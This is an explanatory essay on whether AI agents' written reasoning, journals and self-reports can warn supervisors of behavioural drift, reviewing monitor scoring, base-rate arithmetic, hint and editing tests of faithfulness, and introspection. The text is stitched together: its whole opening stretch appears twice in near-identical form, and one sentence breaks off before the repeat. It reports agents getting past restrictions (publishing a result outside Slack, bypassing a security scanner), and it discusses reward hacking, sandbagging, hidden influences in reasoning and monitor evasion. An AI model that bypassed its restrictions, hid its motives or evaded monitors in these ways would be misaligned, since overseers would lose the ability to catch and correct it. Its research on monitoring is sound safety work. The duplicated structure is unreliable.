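# Can AI agents' self-reports and journals give early warning of behavioural drift?

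## What an early warning from an agent's own words would have to do

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that gives it a task and some tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reads all of its input, and the loop starts again. A simple errand takes a few rounds of this loop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents that work for hours, days or even weeks.

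Such agents run on models that can read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent, warns that messages, files and command output fill the window quickly and that performance degrades as it fills. So developers have agents take notes. A talk page from the developer conference AI Engineer (2026) describes one method, in which the first session turns a request such as "build a browser" into a feature list, a progress file and a few other files, and every later session begins by reading the progress file.

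A long-running agent leaves a lot of writing behind, much of it about its own plans, its reasons for choosing one option over another, and the work it has finished. Such writing is self-report, which means anything an AI system writes about its own states, intentions, tendencies or past actions. Supervisors would like to use self-reports to find out that an agent is going wrong before the agent does damage.

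### Why an agent's behaviour drifts

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts, away from its instructions or its earlier measured behaviour. An odd action counts as drift only if it becomes a habit. Drift can happen in several ways, which leave different traces in what the agent writes.

The model itself can change, because some agents go on training on tasks they set themselves, which alters their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training and found that safety scores fell in every model that had trained on its own data. In two of these models, tested every ten training steps, the decline was gradual. An agent that operated a computer refused harmful instructions before the training and carried them out afterwards.

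Memory can have a similar effect while the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software work, then gave it those strategies while it handled harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although nobody had attacked it. They also describe a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, so it starts offering refunds to people who never asked. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, argue on conceptual grounds that the danger grows when agents rewrite their own memory, because repeated summarising distorts facts and the errors persist. In such cases, the notes a supervisor would search for signs of drift may also be causing it.

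Long contexts cause further problems. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated stock market where profit and low emissions required different purchases. Its drift score amounts to the share of money in the wrong stocks once the agent has invested its whole budget. Most recent models scored close to zero over 30 steps of pressure to abandon the goal. When the same models took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, several drifted too.

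Some of those agents identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it, so a supervisor reading only their statements of purpose would have found nothing wrong. Ambiguous instructions explain part of this failure, because GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the prompt specified that the goal applied to stocks already in the portfolio.

Another source of pressure is a task that the agent cannot finish within its rules. OpenAI reports that earlier models would stop at a barrier and return to the user, while its long-running model often kept trying. In one case, that model had instructions to post a result only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions to publish it elsewhere. In another, it got around a security scanner and wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing so. Those statements were a clear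 signal, but OpenAI does not report how much time passed between them and the action, so it is unclear whether anyone could have acted on them in time.

### Five kinds of self-report

Agents write about themselves at different moments and for different readers, and the moment largely decides whether a warning is possible.

| Kind of self-report | When the agent writes it | For whom | Could it come early enough? |
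|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (chain of thought): the text a model produces before an answer or action | Before each step | Mainly the model's own use | Yes, often by only one step, by more if the agent plans ahead |
| Answers to questions about itself | Whenever someone asks, even before deployment | The questioner | Yes, earliest of all, if the answers are accurate |
| Journals (notes for later reading) and identity files (a stored description of the agent's values, limits and goals) | During a session or at its end | The agent's own later sessions | Yes, if the drift builds up over several sessions |
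| Accounts of past actions | After the act | A user or investigator | Not for that act, perhaps for the next |
| Trained alarm signals: reports that developers train a model to give when it misbehaves | Depends on the training | A monitor | Only if the training rewards a report before the act |

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads an agent's text or actions and raises alarms. AI companies and governments already use models as monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

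The table does not cover accuracy, and early reports can be inaccurate. Answers to direct questions offer the longest notice, but *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found almost no correlation between models' forecasts of their own conduct and what they did. An account given after the fact may be more accurate, but it comes too late for the action it describes. An honest report of a shortcut on Monday can still help someone decide whether to run the agent on Tuesday.

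### Warning before the act

An early warning is a signal that appears before the misbehaviour, distinguishes it from normal operation and leaves time to act. *PrefixGuard* (2026) contrasts a cockpit alarm, which helps the pilot during the flight, with a black box, which helps investigators afterwards. Lead time is the interval between the first text that could have raised an alarm and the harmful action.

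Most ways of scoring a monitor ignore lead time. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show how badly this can mislead. They studied a harmless failure in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it hits its length limit. In each failed response, they marked the onset, the first word-fragment (token) of the repetition. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged no more than a fixed share of healthy responses, and checked whether the first alarm came before or after the onset.

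One of the study's monitors checked only whether a response had reached the maximum length. It scored almost perfectly on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones, although it could fire only when the failure was over. Monitors that read the model's internal activity had near-identical AUROC scores but differed greatly in how early they gave warning. On two of three models, their median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began, and on the third it came afterwards. Repetition is very different from sabotage, and these monitors did not read self-reports, but the same scoring problem applies to monitors that do. A study that runs a monitor over finished transcripts has measured detection, not early warning.

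The lead time a warning must give depends on what happens after the alarm. OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to look, so a warning one step ahead may be enough. A team that reviews flagged sessions every morning needs the warning a day ahead.

### Telling drifting agents from normal ones

Drift is presumably rare in most deployments, so a monitor that seldom flags normal sessions can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions and 100 of them drift. Its monitor catches 80% of the drifting sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900), so only about 7% of its alarms are real.

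In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that drift, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the number of false alarms to about 100, so roughly 44% of alarms would be real. Improving the catch rate would help far less. If the monitor caught all 100 drifting sessions but its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, only 9% of its alarms would be real.

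*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this arithmetic to models used as monitors. The models read the opening steps of 1,000 invented action sequences, cut off before anything overtly unethical happened, and predicted how each would end. To count as informative, a monitor had to miss no more than a quarter of the bad sequences, and at least 70% of its flags had to be right if 8% of sequences were bad. No tested model met both conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false flags but missed 31% of the bad sequences, while Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14% but about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Stronger models have appeared since. The 8% figure comes from the share of malicious requests among user queries. Genuine drift may be much rarer, in which case a larger share of flags would be false.

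I would not read 7% as a verdict against a monitor, though.

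## What an early warning from an agent's own words would have to do

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a task and some tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model reads the whole input again before writing its next step. A simple task takes a few of these cycles. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents that work for hours, days or even weeks.

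Such agents can read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent, warns that messages, files and command output fill the window quickly and that performance degrades as it fills. So developers have agents take notes. A talk page from the developer conference AI Engineer (2026) describes one method. The first session turns a request, such as building a browser, into a feature list, a progress file and a few other files, and every later session begins by reading the progress file.

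A long-running agent writes a lot, and much of it is about the agent itself, including its plans, its reasons for choosing one option over another, and what it has finished. This is self-report, which means anything an AI system writes about its own states, intentions, tendencies or past actions. The people who supervise agents would like to use self-reports to detect that an agent is going wrong before it does any damage.

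### Why an agent's behaviour drifts

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts, away from its instructions or its earlier measured behaviour. A single odd action does not count as drift unless it becomes a habit. Drift can happen in several ways, which leave different traces in what the agent writes.

The model itself can change. Some agents keep training on tasks they set themselves, which alters their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such self-training and found that safety scores fell in every model that had trained on data it had generated itself. When they repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, the scores fell gradually. An agent that operated a computer refused harmful instructions before its training and carried them out afterwards.

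Memory can cause similar drift while the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software work, then gave it those strategies while it handled harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% without any attack. They also describe a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, so it starts offering refunds to people who didn't ask for them. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, argue on conceptual grounds that the danger grows when agents rewrite their own memory, because repeated summarising distorts facts and the errors persist. In these cases, the notes that a supervisor would search for signs of drift may also be causing it.

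OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated stock market where profit and low emissions required different purchases. Once an agent has invested its whole budget, their drift score amounts to the share of money in the wrong stocks. The newer models stayed close to zero over 30 steps of pressure to abandon the goal, but several of them drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted.

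Some of those agents identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it, so a supervisor reading only their statements of purpose would have found nothing wrong. Ambiguous instructions explain part of this failure. GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently once the prompt stated that its budget included the stocks it already held.

An agent can also come under pressure when it cannot finish a task within its rules. OpenAI reports that earlier models would stop at a barrier and return to the user, while its long-running model often kept trying. In one case, that model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions to publish a result that it had instructions to post only to Slack, a workplace chat service. In another, it got around a security scanner and wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing so. These statements were a clear signal, but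 OpenAI does not report how much time passed between them and the action, so we don't know whether anyone could have acted on them in time.

### Five kinds of self-report

Agents write about themselves at different moments and for different readers, and the moment largely decides whether a warning is possible.

| Kind of self-report | When the agent writes it | For whom | Could it come early enough? |
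|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (chain of thought): the text a model produces before an answer or action | Before each step | Mainly the model's own use | Yes, often by only one step, by more if the agent plans ahead |
| Answers to questions about itself | Whenever someone asks, even before deployment | The questioner | Yes, earliest of all, if the answers are accurate |
| Journals (notes that the agent later reads back) and identity files (a stored description of its values, limits and goals) | During a session or at its end | The agent's own later sessions | Yes, if the drift builds up over several sessions |
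| Accounts of past actions | After the act | A user or investigator | Not for that act, perhaps for the next |
| Trained alarm signals: reports that developers train a model to give when it misbehaves | Depends on the training | A monitor | Only if the model learns to report before the act |

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads an agent's text or actions and raises alarms. AI companies and governments already use models as monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

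Answers to direct questions give the longest notice, but they can be inaccurate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found almost no correlation between models' forecasts of their own conduct and what they did. An account given after the fact can be more accurate, but it comes too late for the action it describes. It can still warn of later behaviour, since an honest report of a shortcut on Monday is useful to anyone deciding whether to run the agent on Tuesday.

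### Warning before the act

An early warning is a signal that appears before the misbehaviour, distinguishes it from normal operation and leaves time to act. *PrefixGuard* (2026) contrasts an aircraft's black box, which helps investigators afterwards, with a cockpit alarm, which helps the pilot. Lead time is the interval between the first text that could have raised an alarm and the harmful action.

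Common ways of scoring a monitor don't account for lead time. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* how badly this can mislead. They studied a failure in which a model repeats itself until it hits its length limit. They marked where the repetition began in each failed response, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged no more than a fixed share of healthy responses. They then checked whether the first alarm came before or after the repetition began.

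One of their monitors only checked whether a response had reached the maximum length. It scored almost perfectly on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones, although it could fire only after the failure was over. Monitors that read the model's internal activity had near-identical AUROC scores but differed widely in how early they warned. Their median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens (word fragments) before the failure began on two of three models, and after it began on the third. The failure was repetition, which is very different from sabotage, and these monitors did not read self-reports. But the same scoring problem applies to self-reports, because a study that only runs a monitor over finished transcripts measures detection rather than early warning.

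The lead time needed depends on what happens after the alarm. OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to look, and a warning one step ahead may be enough for that. A team that reviews alarms every morning needs the warning a day ahead.

### Telling drifting agents from normal ones

Drift is presumably rare in most deployments, so even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions and 100 of them drift. Its monitor catches 80% of the drifting sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900), so only about 7% of its alarms are real.

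In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that drift, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of false alarms to about 100, so roughly 44% of alarms would be real. Improving the catch rate would help far less. If a monitor caught all 100 drifting sessions but kept the old 1% false-alarm rate, only 9% of its alarms would be real.

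*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to models acting as monitors. Each model read the opening steps of synthetic action sequences, stopping before anything overtly unethical happened, and predicted how each sequence would end. To count as informative, a monitor had to miss no more than a quarter of the bad sequences, and at least 70% of its flags had to be right in a population where 8% of sequences were bad. No tested model met both requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false flags but missed 31% of the bad sequences. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong. Stronger models have appeared since. The 8% is a proxy based on the share of malicious requests among user queries, and genuine drift may be much rarer.

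A monitor can still be useful if only 7% of its alarms are real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how many sessions people can review, and cites an earlier protocol that sends 2% of runs to human reviewers. The 1,079 alarms above are about 1% of sessions, so they would fit within that limit, provided the reviewers stay alert through a dozen false alarms for every real one. The requirement loosens further when responding to an alarm takes little effort. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates the break-even point for alarms that only prompt a model to rethink a step. In the most favourable case, the alarm can be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve overall accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that often abandons sound work when prompted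 to reconsider, needs alarms that are right at least 56% of the time.

### Adding something to the action log

Supervisors can already record every command an agent runs, so reading its words is worthwhile only if they reveal something the commands do not, or reveal the same thing sooner.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data an agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used and whether anyone can undo its actions. The monitor does not use the agent's reasoning. They used 285 training runs to estimate how often agents move from one risk level to the next, and from that calculated the chance of a violation within a few steps. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with an 11.8% false-alarm rate.

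The kind of task may account for most of this result, so it may not be as high a bar for self-reports as it looks. In their data, every communication task ended in a violation, as did 80% of data-handling tasks and under 4% of the rest. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without looking at any actions, would have caught 97% of violations across all 357 runs with a false-alarm rate of 12%. A fair test of self-reports should therefore compare drifting and normal agents on the same task.

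OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors reading the written reasoning did far better than monitors reading only actions and final outputs. This advantage is not guaranteed, though. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a monitor judge whether hints that appealed to authority had changed a model's answers. On a small set of cases, the monitor judged correctly, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer.

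### Unfaithful but useful, true but late

Faithfulness is how well written reasoning reflects the factors that determined the output. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from an agent's text and actions that it is misbehaving. Monitorability does not require faithfulness, though people often assume it does.

A coding agent might write that it will delete a failing test to keep the project tidy, when its real reason is that a project without failing tests scores higher. The stated reason is false, but the warning is still useful because the agent states its plan before deleting the test. If the agent instead deletes the test silently and writes in its closing summary that it did so because it could not make the test pass, the summary may be entirely true, but it comes too late to warn anyone of the deletion.

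Readers can misjudge a model's reasoning even when it is informative. In a second experiment, on security flaws in code, Li and colleagues found modest evidence that a stated reasoning step corresponded to something inside the model that affected its answers. A panel of three models then graded the analyses. Although the panel was given the correct answer, it matched the human grades less often than it would have by giving every analysis the same grade.

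### Signal or narration

On one reading, an agent's words are part of how it acts. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose reading models' reasoning for the intent to misbehave, while warning that the opportunity may be fragile. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes the strongest case for this idea by treating the reasoning as a tool for memory and planning, and putting less weight on whether it is an accurate account. A scheme too complicated to carry out without working it through in text has to appear in that text. The argument is stronger for an agent that works across sessions, since a plan that depends on memory must survive in its files. But the argument applies to fewer cases than it first seems to, because an agent that has simply forgotten an instruction has no plan to write down.

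An agent's written reasoning may instead be post-hoc narration, a plausible account that played no part in producing the action. Even when the reasoning appears before the action, the model may have already settled on the action and be supplying a reason that fits. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges treating such text as an explanation of the model, and estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using written reasoning do so. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued something similar about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know*: we explain our own behaviour from theories about what plausibly causes what, and are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. In one experiment they review, people whose attitudes had just shifted reported that they had held the new attitude all along. If an agent did the same, it could drift a long way without recording any change in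 its journal.

Neither reading has to hold for every kind of self-report, and narration can still give warning if the agent announces an act before carrying it out. Transcripts alone won't show which reading is right, because under either one a sensible reason would appear before most actions. Experiments that alter the reasoning and then check whether the action changes can distinguish between the two.

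## Experiments that test whether written reasoning drives the action

If written reasoning is only narration, changing it should not change the action. Researchers check this with editing tests, in which they cut or alter the reasoning and then ask for an answer. In hint tests, they instead add something to the question that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Most of this work uses single questions rather than long agent runs, so applying the results to agents requires some caution.

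### Editing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, cut each sample short after every sentence, and asked for an answer each time. If the answer after a given sentence matches the answer after the full reasoning, the later sentences made no difference. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

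They also had another model insert a mistake into one sentence of the assistant's reasoning, then let the assistant continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The assistant had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6% and picked a wrong option, even though the question still said 24%. In that case, the written reasoning affected the answer.

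Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra processing time alone does not explain why reasoning helps. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the benefit did not come from a code hidden in the phrasing.

Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Models also relied on reasoning less when addition problems were easier, presumably because a model that can already do a sum has little need to write out the steps.

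An editing test can show that a model uses its written reasoning, but not that the reasoning is complete. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may depend on its written steps and still leave out other computation that mattered.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, ran the truncation test on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two models trained to reason at length before answering. At each cut, they compared three predictions of the final answer: the answer the model gave when forced to stop there, the prediction of a small classifier reading the model's internal activity, and the prediction of another model that saw only the text so far. On general-knowledge exam questions, the forced answer and the classifier were accurate from early on, but the model reading the text needed much more of it. The two models being tested had in effect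 chosen an answer and kept writing as if undecided. On graduate-level science questions, this mismatch almost vanished for DeepSeek-R1 and shrank by about half for GPT-OSS-120B.

The mismatch costs a supervisor lead time. The choice still becomes readable before the model answers, but later than it could have.

### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, shows how a hint test works:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
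2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of these have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple ratio:

faithfulness score = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

Suppose a researcher asks 500 questions and the hint changes the model's answer to 120 of them. If the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning for 48 of those 120, the score is 48/120, or 40%. The score excludes the other 380 questions, including any where the model mentioned the hint and rejected it.

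A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of those 120 might have changed without a hint. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, account for this by sampling each question many times. Suppose a model picks an option 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. Then the hint must have influenced at least (60 − 20)/60, or two thirds, of the cases where the model picked that option with the hint. If the reasoning credits the hint in only 10% of those cases, it reveals at most 15% of the influence (10% divided by two thirds).

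The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts, for instance by including worked examples whose correct answers were always in the same position. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the models' answers followed the bias while their reasoning gave other explanations. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that later reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than earlier models, though this does not make them highly faithful.

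Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young gives their scores as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. This figure is more worrying for drift than the other two because it concerns a habit the model acquired rather than its response to a single hint.

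### What the 2026 tests found

Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the same six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning for the five kinds that add text to the question. Across 10,276 answers influenced by hints, the score averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference between models.

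This result is not directly comparable with Chen's 25% and 39%. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The scores also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. A second method, which accepted certain keywords as proof of acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to a panel of models, raised the average to 82.6% and the score for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Most of the gap for the professor hint probably consists of reasoning that mentions the professor without clearly relying on the professor's opinion. A bare mention might be enough to alert a supervisor, but a model can also mention a hint and then ignore it, so counting mentions would add false alarms.

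How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4% of influenced cases and a tip about the automated grader in 77.7%. They were least likely to acknowledge a remark that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, doing so 35.5% of the time. The first two results are encouraging because using those hints resembles misconduct. The third is less encouraging for agents that work from notes, because following their own earlier decisions is similar to relying on that remark.

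Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers shown to users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* offers an explanation. Training rewards the output directly but shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to that output, so the reasoning can contain things the model has been trained to leave out of its output. A supervisor who reads only an agent's messages to the user may therefore miss much of what its reasoning contains.

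Subtler influences are harder to find. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark, such as one about an airline's labour practices. Depending on the model, the remark changed 31% to 53% of choices. A judge that knew which remark to look for found its influence in the reasoning for only 16% of the changed choices. When the user instead told the models to act on the remark and hide that they had done so, the figure rose to 62%, because the instruction appeared in the reasoning. Tests that order a model to misbehave secretly may therefore make reasoning look more revealing than it would be if the agent drifted on its own.

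After an instruction to base their analysis on practical factors such as price and timing, the remark changed almost as many of the models' choices as before, but the share of switches in which the judge found its influence in the reasoning fell from 16% to 5%. In coding tasks where models chose a software library, the judge found the influence of casual remarks in 93% of switches. For the three Claude models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, so the full text may have revealed more.

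Developers' own tests cover newer models, with mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's evidence that the model can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its models but that the more powerful ones are improving. They also found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. A full set would need several designs, because hint tests check for reasons invented after the choice, editing tests check for text that does not match the underlying computation, and rewording tests check for hidden codes.

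### Reasoning a model needs and reasoning that decorates

A model can choose C because of a professor's tip, without working anything out, and then write a plausible argument for C. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that earlier failures came from cases like this, where the model did not need its reasoning to reach the answer. A language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so longer calculations have to pass through the text, where later steps can use the results of earlier ones. This fits METR's point that a complicated scheme has to appear in the text.

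Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by turning their remarks into puzzles. For example, they replaced a statement that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws with facts scattered through the prompt: one company operates the airline, a second handles its baggage, and the second was fined for withholding overtime pay. A model had to connect these facts to act on the information. On the remarks they could convert this way, the judge's success rate rose from 12% to 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 6% to 76%.

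That only partly supports the argument, because the judge still missed about half of the switches. Puzzles with six links were enough to make most of the models write out their reasoning, but the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen. As models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, fewer plans will be complicated enough to require written reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues also found that a model's written reasoning can fail to identify what influenced its answer. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 details about each patient. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so its reasoning could not be a justification for an answer it already had. They then removed one detail at a time and sampled new answers. The patient's sex had influenced at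 least 19% of the correct answers, and a record of a query about the hormone thyroxine had influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a factor in its reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had used its reasoning for the lab values and considered the patient's sex only when it answered. They took reasoning that the model had written without seeing this detail, added the detail to the patient's record, and asked for an answer from the same reasoning. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the effect therefore came from the detail changing the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

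Bürger and colleagues suggest that written reasoning will reveal what a supervisor is looking for only when the model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on that thing. They have not tested this, but they think the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which found almost no hidden influence, probably met this condition. If they are right, written reasoning should reveal some forms of drift much better than others. An agent that is working out how to get past a security scanner has to do much of that work in the text. But an agent that has come to favour quick fixes may lean only slightly towards them at each step, and its reasoning could look ordinary throughout.

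### Omitted cues and missed warnings

Written reasoning may still be useful as a warning despite the results of the hint tests. In a typical hint test, the reasoning leaves out the hint that led the model to choose C but still shows that it is about to choose C. A supervisor may not need to know the true reason for an action to stop it, as with the coding agent that gave a false reason for deleting a test.

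The conclusion holds better when the act looks innocent and only the reason for it is alarming, as in sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The wrong answers are harmless in themselves and look like honest mistakes, so if the written reasoning omits the motive, the supervisor has very little evidence of it.

Long tasks also give a supervisor more than one chance to notice an improper influence. Suppose the influence affects an agent at ten steps and the reasoning mentions it 25% of the time. If the mentions are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At a rate of 2%, the probability is about 18%. Real mentions are unlikely to be independent, because whatever keeps an influence out of the reasoning once will probably do so again. In the thyroid study, 1,000 samples per case still produced almost no mentions.

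A more direct test is whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They avoided planted hints because they expect stronger models to stop falling for them, which would leave nothing to score. Instead, each model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

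gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 76% is a gain of 6/30, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The conclusion held when the predictors read the models' reasoning instead of their explanations. A model's own explanation also helped the predictors more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

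So the explanations contain information about later behaviour, but some are misleading. Between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved, although a supervisor who trusted its explanation would have predicted that it would not.

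Reasoning can also be faithful but poorly monitored because the monitor misses what it shows. In the study of security flaws described in the previous section, Li and colleagues found that the panel of models marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one that blamed a memory error on a mechanism that could not have caused it. Two human reviewers, one of whom worked from exactly the same material as the panel, agreed with each other moderately well. This suggests that the material contained information the panel failed to use, a problem that more faithful reasoning would not have fixed.

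Li and colleagues' experiment with appeals to authority shows the reverse. The monitor succeeded, and 73% of the reasoning samples mentioned the authority. But seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the model failed, so it is unknown whether those mentions reflect how the hint worked. Li and colleagues would let a university use this monitor to check a tutoring assistant's answers to similar questions and flag those swayed by a hint, but they would not let it show students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

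Faithful reasoning may still be easier to monitor on the whole, and Li and colleagues do not deny that imperfect reasoning can be useful. They ask for separate evidence because omissions in the reasoning and mistakes by its reader need different remedies. A better reader cannot find a danger that the reasoning omits, and making the reasoning more faithful will not help if the reader overlooks a danger it already states.

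## Experiments on whether models can observe their own internal states

An agent that writes "I notice I am cutting corners" in its journal may be introspecting, which means that an internal state caused the report and the model did not infer that state from outside evidence. But the agent may instead have found three skipped tests in its log, or written what a conscientious person would put in a work diary. A supervisor who already has the log learns something new only if the agent introspected.

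The entry would read the same in all three cases, so researchers insert a known state into the model and see whether its self-report changes.

### Concept injection

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in these numbers. To find the direction for a word such as "bread", Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, prompted a model with "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the answer, and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. Injection adds the resulting pattern *v* to the activations *h* of one layer while the model is doing something else:

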